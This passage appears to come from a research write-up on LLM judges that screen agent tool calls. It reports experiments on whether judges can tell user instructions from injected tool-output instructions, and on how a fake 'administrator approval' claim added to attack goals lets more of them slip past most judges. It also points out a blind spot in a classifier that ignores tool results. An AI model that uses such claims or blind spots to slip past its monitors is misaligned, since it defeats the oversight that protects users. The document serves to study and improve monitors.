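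Ray's most controlled experiment tested whether a judge does better when it is given the source of an instruction. It used 123 matched pairs with identical instructions and tool calls. The instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, which has no authority, in the other. A judge that saw only the call would score 0.5, on a scale that works like the AUC. When given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.97, one with 3 billion scored 0.56, and one with half a billion scored 0.50. The 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same risk score in 108 of the 123 pairs.

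More text also gives an attacker more ways to influence the judge. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the attackers' goals and changed nothing else. At a fixed cut-off, the share of these goals that went undetected rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

Claude Code's classifier avoids some of this danger by ignoring tool results, but those results may contain the fact the decision depends on. If an agent looked up Alice's account number and then paid it, a classifier built this way would see a payment to a number that isn't in the user's request, and could not tell whether the account belonged to Alice or to Mallory.
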